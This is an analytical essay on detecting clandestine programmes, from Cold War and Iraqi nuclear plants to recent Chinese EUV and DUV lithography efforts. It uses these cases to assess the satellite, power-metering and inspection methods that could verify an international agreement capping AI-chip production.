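In most well-documented cases, a secret programme came to light because somebody talked or because inspectors got inside. Satellite images and electricity data were more useful once analysts knew where to look. The best test cases are nuclear weapons programmes, which also depend on special plants and which intelligence agencies have searched for since the 1940s. Two recent Chinese lithography programmes are closer to a secret scanner project, but less is public about them.

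### The Urals power grid

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise this share, and the first big ones used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, and slightly more of the lighter atoms get through each time. This takes so much electricity that an analyst can estimate a plant's output from its power use.

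In the late 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much power the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals, used. The agency already knew of the plant, a plutonium site at Kyshtym and a closed complex of unknown purpose near Nizhnyaya Tura. But Soviet censors kept nearly everything about the region's power supply out of print. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how a CIA colleague, Charles Reeves, got around this censorship.

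In August 1958 Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for Boston's electricity company, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the Urals grid's control room from *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, lines and substations, with tape over the names and meters. Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how its lines connected. A British delegation had visited two other stations in 1957 and reported eight generators at one and five at the other. The wall had boards with matching numbers of dots.

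Filling in the rest took about five more months. By his own count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. Balloon cameras had also photographed forest clearings cut for power lines. One clue came from an anniversary book on the region's electricity, which described a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, the regional capital. When Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead.

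In April 1959 Reeves estimated the load at Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 per cent, the load at Kyshtym at 150 megawatts, give or take 30 per cent, and the load at the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 megawatts. A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and the Nizhnyaya Tura complex that July. The pictures showed that the estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk was only about 10 per cent too high, and that the complex made and stored nuclear weapons, which Reeves could not have learned from its load.

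This was a success for electricity data, but the plant was a very easy target. A 1961 CIA report put the power capacity of the Urals at about 6,500 megawatts, so Verkh Neyvinsk needed around 15 per cent of it. An EUV scanner drawing 1.3 megawatts would have needed 0.02 per cent. Reeves's 15 per cent margin of error was 150 megawatts, enough to run 115 scanners. The Soviet Union had also built a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to supply the two northern sites, whereas a scanner doesn't need its own power station.

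The estimate also came late. *Cold War Atomic Intel* reports that the Soviet Union started building these sites in 1946 and 1947, about 12 years before Reeves finished the estimate. CIA analysts had wanted photographs much earlier, hoping to work out a plant's electricity and cooling-water use from them. But in December 1949 the US Secretary of State refused to let a bomber fly over the Urals to take them, according to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*.

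### Iraq's plant at Tarmiya

Iraq chose a different method, electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. The United States used calutrons to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then gave them up because they needed so much electricity and equipment. Physics Today reported in 1992 that the Iraqis said their decision to enrich uranium in secret dated from 1981, when Israel bombed their Osirak reactor.

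Iraq's calutron programme was large and used a lot of electricity, so satellites should have had a good chance of revealing it. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had always assumed that they would spot such a project in its infancy, but they also believed that no country would bother with a technology from the Second World War. Analysts who did not expect calutrons were unlikely to recognise the buildings made for them.

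Iraq developed the machines in existing buildings at Tuwaitha, its openly known nuclear centre, and built a production plant at Tarmiya. The United States had images of Tarmiya before the 1991 Gulf War, but its analysts did not recognise the plant's purpose. Electricity came through an underground cable from a substation of about 150 megawatts several kilometres away, so there were no large pylons or transformers beside the building to suggest how much power it needed.

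According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq moved large saucer-shaped objects to Tarmiya in the early summer of 1991, after the Gulf War and just before the first visit by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This allowed outsiders to identify the calutron programme, and a second inspection confirmed what the site was for. Iraq had taken much of the equipment apart and hidden it, but eventually handed it over. Outsiders therefore identified the plant from equipment out in the open, which was probably there only because inspectors were coming.

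Tarmiya does not show that a search for electricity use would have failed. Iraq was still installing equipment in 1991 and had started only some of the machines, so the actual load was probably far below 150 megawatts. A finished plant might have been easier to notice. Iraq was also careful about what it bought and from whom. *EMIS Procurement*, a case study by the Institute for Science and International Security, describes this care as a critical part of keeping the programme secret.

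Gsponer (2001), a physicist in Geneva, disputes the official view that nobody knew about the programme before the war. He says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons. But he did not write a report on this until 1995, after inspectors had found the machines, so it is hard to tell how firm the conclusion was at the time. Even if he was right about the technology, he could not have identified a plant, because Iraq had not yet built one.

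### Centrifuge plants

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with far less electricity than gaseous diffusion does. Each centrifuge spins the gas in a tube so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, and a plant links many centrifuges in a chain called a cascade. In Physics Today (2008), Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp write that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant or canteen, compared with 10,000 for a gaseous diffusion plant. They conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect a centrifuge plant, and that its building can look like any other industrial building.

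A hall for assembling EUV scanners would be much closer to the centrifuge plant in power density. If each machine in progress takes up 1,000 to 2,000 square metres and draws 1.3 megawatts for a third of the time, the hall would average roughly 200 to 400 watts per square metre. According to *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, commercial satellite images can reveal whether a large diffusion plant is running, in part through vapour from its cooling towers. A scanner hall would not need cooling towers nearly as large.

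In 1960, the contractor Union Carbide told the US government that a small secret centrifuge plant would be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. It expected the plant to draw 4 megawatts and fit into a building of "modest dimensions" (National Security Archive, 2012). Later estimates are lower. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) considers 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design, which would need 500 square metres and 200 kilowatts to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that a plant for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and could run on one diesel generator.

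The table puts these plants on the same scale as a scanner.

| Facility | Load (MW) | Number of 1.3 MW scanners with the same load |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge diffusion plant, United States, 1959 | about 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Verkh Neyvinsk diffusion plant | about 1,000 | 770 |
| Kyshtym plutonium site | about 150 | 115 |
| Tarmiya calutron plant | up to 150 (substation capacity) | 115 |
| Small centrifuge plant, 1960 estimate | 4 | 3 |
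| Beginner's hall for five EUV scanners a year | 3.3 on average | 2.5 |
| One EUV scanner | 1.3 | 1 |
| Plant with 1,000 Pakistani-type centrifuges | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Physicists have looked for other signs of a centrifuge plant, with little success. The pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and hardly any uranium leaks out. The motors produce a magnetic field, which falls with the cube of the distance. Habib calculated that a sensor could detect a plant with 1,000 unshielded motors from 0.5 to 3 kilometres away, but that a centimetre of aluminium around each motor would cut this to a few hundred metres at most. Such a sensor could help to check a suspected building, but not to search a whole country.

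In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp draws on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries to argue that nearly any state could now build them without foreign help. He calls detecting a secret programme "enormously difficult". *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reviewed the available sensors and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system, partly because simple countermeasures work.

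Iran's centrifuge programme received its first designs and parts in 1987, but the public learned of it only in August 2002. Habib notes that an opposition group had to identify the site at Natanz. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants, and IAEA inspectors then found that it had failed to declare earlier experiments. Satellite images become much more useful once a site is known. At Pakistan's Kahuta plant, images with one-metre resolution show the production areas clearly enough for analysts to estimate the scale of enrichment.

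### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

On 17 December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a working EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, and Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) noted the report the same day. The machine was complete by early 2025, roughly nine to 12 months before the public heard about it. It was producing EUV light but had not made any working chips.

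Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* retells the report in detail. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names with matching identity cards. After failing to copy ASML's compact design, the team settled for a much larger machine that could produce more power. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts from other machines while cameras filmed their desks. Huawei employees on the chip teams often slept at work during the week, and those with the most sensitive tasks had restricted access to their phones.

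Nearly all of this information came from people. Two people with direct knowledge described the machine, and a third source supported the account of Huawei's coordinating role, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. Reuters also reviewed auction listings showing that older ASML equipment was still on sale in China in October 2025. These support the claim that the team used second-hand parts, but ordinary chipmakers buy old equipment too. Modern Diplomacy's account mentions no satellite image, building permit or electricity figure.

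The Chinese programme must have produced physical signs. Its machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and would draw a megawatt or more with a commercial-strength light source, but many factories in Shenzhen draw as much. The programme clearly differs from a secret centrifuge plant only in the number of people involved. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people built a working cascade in the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, whereas the Chinese effort involves thousands of engineers.

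A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose 3,000 people each know enough to be useful to an outsider, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling one in a given year. The chance that at least one of them talks is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 26 per cent, in one year and 83 per cent over six years. For a team of 15, it is 0.15 per cent a year. Huawei reduces the risk by keeping teams apart, so that few employees understand the whole project.

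The report surprised people who follow the industry closely. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the prototype was already finished by then. He may not have known about it, and he could still be right, because a prototype without good optics is a long way from a commercial scanner. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

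Later news has confirmed the general effort but not the machine. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, wrote in August that the prototype had still not produced any chips. On 29 September 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment and still relied on DUV, according to 凤凰网's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026) (Richard Yu: EUV Scanners Are Key to Advanced Chips and Now in Development in China). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) presents this as an admission of weakness, but Yu's statement was also unusually open for a company whose EUV work is supposed to be secret. In October the start-up Langdao Silex went further and publicly showed its own weak EUV source.

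This openness makes human sources harder to judge. The EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho told Jo that China may announce prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects need to show results and attract money. Both were talking about public announcements, but a leak about a secret project could serve the same purposes. These motives would not influence a satellite image or a power reading, so even weak physical evidence would help to check a story like this one, if the source gave an address.

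### Aishengna's DUV scanners

A second Chinese programme, this one for DUV scanners, came to light on 27 July 2026, when The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The company, which the article did not name, planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

Two days later, Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The story, which The Straits Times also ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), relied on one unnamed person for the company's role. That person said Aishengna had taken over teams from two lithography companies, Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Two people had told The Information about the planned deliveries to SMIC and other chipmakers.

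Company records show that Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has a large registered capital, and has two shareholders, both state-owned: Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. Corporate and recruitment records also show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. This supports the source's claim about the teams, although firms can share an address for other reasons. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its work, but it still had to register and recruit staff.

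The disclosure came two years and 11 months after the company was founded. Anyone with access to the Chinese company register could presumably have found the entry much earlier, but a vague name and a large amount of state capital would not suggest scanners to someone who didn't already suspect them. The records became easy to use once Reuters had the company's name.

Investors seem to have been surprised too, since ASML's shares fell 8 per cent on The Information's report. Funds that trade such shares have good reason to watch for new competitors and can afford satellite images, so the fall suggests that few already knew about the production. But some may have known about the machines and not expected the news to affect the share price.

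Neither report cites images or power data, and power data would have been little help. A DUV immersion scanner draws up to 0.17 megawatts, so the five machines planned for 2026 would draw at most 0.85 megawatts if all ran at once, and the 20 planned for 2027 at most 3.4 megawatts. Actual use would be lower because machines in assembly are off most of the time. By comparison, James puts ASML's output at 130 machines a year.

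In September, more people spoke to the *Financial Times* about the programme. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the FT's report that Huawei invests in lithography suppliers and helps to get their machines into Chinese fabs. SMIC was testing a DUV scanner that Yuliangsheng had co-developed, as was Huawei on its own production lines. Reuters' source put Aishengna in charge of production, but an analyst told the FT that Huawei acts as the project manager. Both may be true, since one company can build the machines while another organises suppliers and customers. Still, human sources have left the programme's structure about as unclear as that of the Guanlan factories.

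The FT also reported that the machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came from second-hand ASML scanners, as many parts of the EUV prototype did, ASML and Zeiss might be able to trace them by serial number, but someone would have to get close enough to the machine to read the number.

### How long the programmes stayed secret

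The table gives the delay between the start of each programme and its public disclosure. It omits Verkh Neyvinsk because the CIA already knew about the plant when Reeves began.

| Programme | Start | Public disclosure | Delay | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | 1981 or later | Summer 1991 | Up to 10 years | Movement of equipment, then inspections |
| Iran's centrifuges | 1987 | August 2002 | About 15 years | Opposition group |
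| Shenzhen EUV prototype | About 2019, finished early 2025 | December 2025 | About 6 years, or 9–12 months from completion | People with direct knowledge |
| Aishengna's DUV scanners | August 2023 | July 2026 | 2 years 11 months | Unnamed sources, with company records |

The starting dates are debatable. The 2019 date comes from Reuters, which described the prototype as the result of a six-year national push for chip independence, but serious work on the machine itself may have begun later. Aishengna took over teams that had started before it existed, and Yuliangsheng was already testing a DUV prototype in 2025. The dates of discovery are also uncertain, because an intelligence agency may know about a programme for years before the public does.

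Even after a long delay, a secret programme may still be discovered in time. A treaty body that wants to cap chip production needs to find the programme before the programme makes scanners in quantity, and building up to that takes time. Iran tested its first complete cascade of 164 centrifuges in April 2006, more than three years after the disclosure. If China meets its 2028 target for working chips, the world will have known about the EUV prototype for at least two years by then. The DUV case left much less time, because production had already begun when the news came out.

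### The programmes nobody found

These cases make detection look easier than it is, because the table cannot include programmes that stayed secret. Suppose a group of programmes start together, and each has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light each year. After ten years, 65 per cent of them are public, with an average delay of about 4.6 years. Once the rest have come to light, the average delay for the whole group will be ten years.

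The best way around this problem is to look at a country that inspectors later searched thoroughly, as they did Iraq after 1991. They eventually found more than 20 nuclear sites there, including 16 main facilities, according to FAS. The US target list on the eve of the war had contained only two nuclear sites. If both were main facilities, the United States had targeted one in eight of them.

A military may choose not to bomb a site it suspects, so a target list doesn't show everything analysts knew. In at least two cases, though, the US seems to have left Iraqi sites off its list because it didn't know their purpose. The Pentagon said it had not attacked the nuclear site at Furat because it thought the site was a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). ISIS's *The Rashdiya Site* (2003) notes, beneath a satellite image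 with two-metre resolution, that nobody outside had discovered the purpose of Rashdiya, Iraq's main centrifuge site, before the war. Sharper images might have shown more of the buildings, but the important work was happening inside.

North Korea shows that a programme can be missing from such a list for years. In July 2008 there were reports of enriched-uranium traces on North Korean documents, but nobody had found an enrichment plant, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp noted at the time. In 2010 North Korea itself showed visiting American scientists a finished centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that satellites had photographed for decades.

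Secrecy among those who find hidden programmes also biases the sample of known cases. Journalists rely on people who talk to them, so the cases they uncover will look like successes for human sources. Intelligence agencies that find a site from images or electricity data have good reasons to keep quiet, because announcing the find would show the other side what to hide. The CIA classified Lowenhaupt's account of the Urals study as secret and did not release it until 1994, 35 years after Reeves finished his estimate. Some agency may already have found a hidden scanner hall by similar means without telling anyone.

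## What would declarations, metering and inspections add?

In most known cases, images and power data became useful only after someone had supplied an address. An agreement could make them useful earlier, because evidence much weaker than proof would be enough to justify a question. An analyst who noticed more chillers than a small building should need could ask the government for an explanation, and inspectors could visit if the answer did not account for them.

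### From 2,000 sites to a short list

Take an illustrative country with 2,000 sites that look like scanner halls, one of which really is a hidden one. An indicator, such as heavy cooling on a small building, flags 80 per cent of real scanner halls and 5 per cent of other sites. On average it flags 0.8 real sites and about 100 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is the real one is:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 100) ≈ 0.8 per cent

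The table adds more indicators that work equally well and independently of each other, and counts only the sites that all of them flag.

| Indicators | Innocent sites left | Chance that a remaining site is real | Chance that the real site is still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.8% | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 11% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 67% | 51% |

Eleven per cent is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but inspectors could visit all five or six sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would allow up to 20 short-notice challenge inspections a year in each country. At that rate, inspectors could visit every site on the two-indicator list within months, but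 the one-indicator list would take five years.

The figure of 2,000 is plausible. The policy journal American Affairs describes a network around Huawei of roughly 2,000 companies in the chip supply chain and about 30 organisations that work on advanced lithography. If an analyst knew that one of those 30 had the hidden site, an organisation flagged by a single indicator would have a 36 per cent chance of being the one. But lithography laboratories have good reasons to own lasers and chillers, so the indicator would flag more of them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the organisations without the site, the chance would fall to 8 per cent, which is still about ten times the chance for a flagged site among the 2,000.

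### Why two indicators are rarely independent

The 11 per cent holds only if innocent sites trigger both indicators for unrelated reasons. But images, permits and power data mostly reflect how much electricity a site uses. A battery factory that uses several megawatts has large chillers, a permit for its substation and a high electricity bill. If power data flag half of the innocent sites that images have already flagged, instead of 5 per cent, about 50 innocent sites remain and the chance that a site flagged by both is real falls to 1.3 per cent.

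The same programme can also avoid producing several indicators at once. Refitting an old factory, for example, removes the need for a foundation pit, most of the permits and perhaps a new grid connection.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of independent methods to find more hidden data centres than any single method. In a search for hidden scanners, satellite images would be most useful alongside evidence that does not depend on a building's size, such as an employee's tip, an order for laser parts, or hydrogen deliveries to a site with no obvious use for the gas.

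### Floor plans and tool lists

If an agreement required countries to list every scanner, an unlisted scanner would be a violation even if nobody had ever switched it on.

Under existing nuclear inspections, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors take measurements and check the layout of the buildings, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Some agreements also cover neighbouring buildings that hold no nuclear material. A chip agreement would need a similar rule so that inspectors get the tool lists for both SMIC fabs connected by a wafer bridge.

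A floor plan lets inspectors compare the rooms they walk through with the outside of the building. A hidden bay of 10 by 20 metres would take up 1 per cent of a 20,000-square-metre cleanroom. Inspectors wouldn't notice that by eye, but they could find the gap with a laser rangefinder.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think fab inspections are highly feasible and could be ready in less than a year. Inspectors would audit inventories, install cameras and interview staff. Wasil and colleagues say inspections could also show how many chips a fab makes and what kind. This would provide a second check on the tool list, because if a fab's output of advanced wafers exceeds what its listed scanners can expose, it must have an unlisted scanner.

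An agreement also has to settle when a programme becomes a violation. Under a simple scanner registry, that might be when somebody completes the first machine. MIRI's draft restricts research that would advance the manufacture of AI chips, so a source test stand could be a violation years before there was any scanner to register. But weak EUV sources have legitimate uses, so governments would probably argue about whether many laboratories were violating the agreement.

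### Meters on the lithography bays

One scanner adds about 1 per cent to the load of a large fab, too little to identify from the site's total. Scher and Thiergart describe power accounting for data centres, in which inspectors compare the measured load with the load they expect from the declared equipment. They warn that this is difficult when old and new chips share a building. It would be harder in a fab, because the machines are far more varied.

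The method would work much better for a single bay than for a whole site. Twenty immersion scanners draw about 3.4 megawatts. If inspectors can predict this to within 5 per cent, they would be off by up to 0.17 megawatts, and an extra EUV scanner would draw more than seven times that. For a whole 104-megawatt site, a 5 per cent error would be 5.2 megawatts, enough to hide four EUV scanners. A hidden DUV scanner would be hard to find even with a meter on the bay, because it draws about as much as the bay's margin of error.

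The operator could power the secret scanner from a cable outside the metered bay, so inspectors would need the right to trace the wiring as well as read the meters. Metering every cable into the building would not be enough. Even if inspectors could account for 99 per cent of a load of about 100 megawatts, the remaining megawatt would be nearly enough to run a scanner.

Inspectors may find it easier to check the pipes. A hydrogen line into a bay that supposedly holds only DUV machines would be much stronger evidence of EUV tools than a high electrical load. A hydrogen meter at the gate could not show whether such tools were present, because a fab also uses hydrogen elsewhere.

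*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, proposes power meters and other sensors for AI data centres. The readings would help show whether the computing an operator declares accounts for all the computing done there. The paper lists the design of suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the problems that still need research. A meter for a scanner bay could be simpler because it would only have to show that a machine was there, but it would still need protection against tampering.

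### Notice of new grid connections

A hall where a beginner builds five scanners a year might need a 10-megawatt connection, which in China is usually small enough to avoid a substation filing. An agreement could require notice of every new connection above 1 megawatt. That would cover the hall and most full-power test stands.

The number of notices would depend heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. At around 1 megawatt, they put the number between 1,325 and 30,000, not counting factories, hospitals and other large customers. A government might therefore send thousands of notices a year, most of them about ordinary buildings.

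The notices would still be useful as a record to check later. If a company said its new connection was for a plastics works, inspectors could ask to see the machines. The rule would also have to cover large increases at existing sites, because a factory with spare capacity can add a scanner without a new connection. The other side would also need a way to audit notices from a state-owned grid company.

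### Visits at short notice

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country with a concern first notifies the other country, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the concerned country, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the agreement's Executive Council approves the request, inspectors must have access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search any vehicle that leaves.

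These deadlines suit a search for finished scanners, because a machine that weighs about 180 tonnes and took months to assemble cannot be removed overnight, especially while inspectors are searching lorries. But the owners of a 15-watt light source would have most of a week between the first question and the visit, which is enough time to dismantle it or convert it into a physics experiment. For small equipment, it might be better to inspect without asking questions first.

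A more serious weakness of the draft is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block a visit to its own scanner hall unless the inspected country is excluded from the decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI took the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

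The other side would at least learn something from a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a lack of cooperation as a presumed violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

Chipmakers would worry about their trade secrets, which lie mostly in process recipes, mask patterns and yields. An inspector looking for an EUV scanner needs none of these. The owner could switch off screens, remove masks and cover equipment unrelated to lithography, while the inspectors looked for a vacuum vessel the size of a bus, hydrogen pipes and a drive laser. MIRI's draft also requires both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

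Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative list privacy-preserving computation as a verification tool. It lets a verifier check a result without seeing the data behind it. This helps with AI software but not with a machine in a cleanroom, which someone has to inspect. They also argue that research and policy work now could lower the costs and security concerns of later agreements. Trial visits to fabs would be a good example of such work.

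Inspectors can sometimes monitor a site without entering it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let them watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at the gate of a scanner factory could count the machines that left. Gate checks at a fab would be less conclusive, because hundreds of other large tools arrive in similar crates and the checks would miss any scanner already inside.

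### Published estimates of hidden chip production

None of these proposals estimates the chance of finding a single hidden scanner. Their estimates concern AI chips, data centres or whole supply chains.

Scher and Thiergart offer the most direct judgement. They think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would probably make it possible to prevent covert chip production "for years". They also describe a secret chip supply chain as very difficult to build, and suggest that regulation and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They point out that it would have to draw on the only hundreds to thousands of experts with the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture. An agreement could track where those experts work, which might have drawn attention to the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen.

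Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden fabs for frontier chips to remain infeasible in the coming years, but say this could change as better algorithms reduce the number and quality of chips needed for dangerous AI. They think hidden data centres would become a problem sooner because they are smaller than fabs.

All of this supports the view that large-scale production could not stay hidden, but the same researchers are much less confident about detecting small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in one test, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Scher and Thiergart think a 6-megawatt cluster of 5,000 AI chips is probably too small to find from its power use. Five EUV scanners would draw only slightly more power than that. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and think the methods countries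 could use soonest are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They say it is unclear how well these three would work, partly because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Even a few hidden scanners could matter. A home-built scanner that exposed 17 wafers an hour without a break could serve about 12,000 wafers a year if each had a dozen critical layers. Roughly 60 large AI chips, at around 800 square millimetres each, fit on a wafer. If only a fifth of them worked, the scanner would still support about 150,000 chips a year. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so one such scanner would add 0.7 per cent to that stock each year. The real increase would be smaller, because no scanner runs all the time and a fab that already uses multi-patterning could have made some of the chips anyway.

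The chips would then need memory, packaging and somewhere to run, and each of these is another chance to detect them under an agreement. If they were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a year's output would fill 15 data centres of about 10 megawatts each, the size that satellites can reliably find. The country could avoid satellite detection by spreading the chips over smaller sites.

Some proposals accept that a small share of chips will go untracked. Plan A, a scheme for joint American and Chinese regulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's stock is about 300,000 chips, or two years' output from that one slow scanner. The plan also assumes that it will be ten years before anyone can build up untrackable computing power.

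That assumption deserves some caution. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the same group expected China to produce immersion DUV scanners on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, news broke that production had started. The forecast may still be right, because five machines a year is hardly commercial scale, but a secret programme would not need to match ASML.

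### Detection delay against build-up time

A programme does little to undermine a production cap until it has several scanners, so inspectors have some time to find it. Suppose ten scanners would be enough to matter. A new producer that takes 18 months to build each machine and delivers five a year would finish the first after a year and a half and the tenth after about 3.3 years. The development work before that also takes time. China's EUV effort began around 2019 and aims for working chips in 2028, nine years later.

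The table shows the chance of discovery before the tenth scanner, for different chances of discovery per year. All the figures are illustrative.

| Chance of discovery per year | If the search starts with series production (3.3 years) | If it starts with development (12.3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 47% |
| 10% | 29% | 73% |
| 25% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | over 99% |

A search that begins only when the factory opens needs a very high chance of detection each year to succeed. Starting with the first laboratories adds years to the search, so a much lower annual chance can be enough. However, the actual chance is probably lowest in those early years, when the work looks like ordinary physics.

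The known cases took about three to 15 years to become public, so some but not all would have met this deadline. Aishengna's DUV programme came fairly close to the deadline. Under its reported plans, the tenth machine would be finished around the end of March 2027, eight months after the public learned of the programme.

Regular inspections could greatly improve the odds of finding hidden scanners in known fabs. If each visit had only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden scanner, four visits a year would find it within the year 59 per cent of the time, and 13 visits over 3.3 years would find it almost 95 per cent of the time. But these figures assume that the visits are independent. If the first team missed a bay behind a false wall, the next team would probably miss it too, unless the inspectors changed their methods or an employee told them where to look.

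Other countries would also need time to react to a violation, a step Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Under MIRI's procedure, inspectors could reach a suspicious building little more than a week after a first question, if the council agreed quickly. Stopping the programme could take far longer. Iran, for example, was still expanding its enrichment work more than three years after the public learned of it.

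Scher and Thiergart warn that highly capable AI could change these calculations by speeding up research or finding new ways to make advanced chips. If AI cut development from nine years to three, a search with a 10 per cent chance of success each year would have a 49 per cent chance of finding the programme before its tenth scanner, down from 73 per cent.
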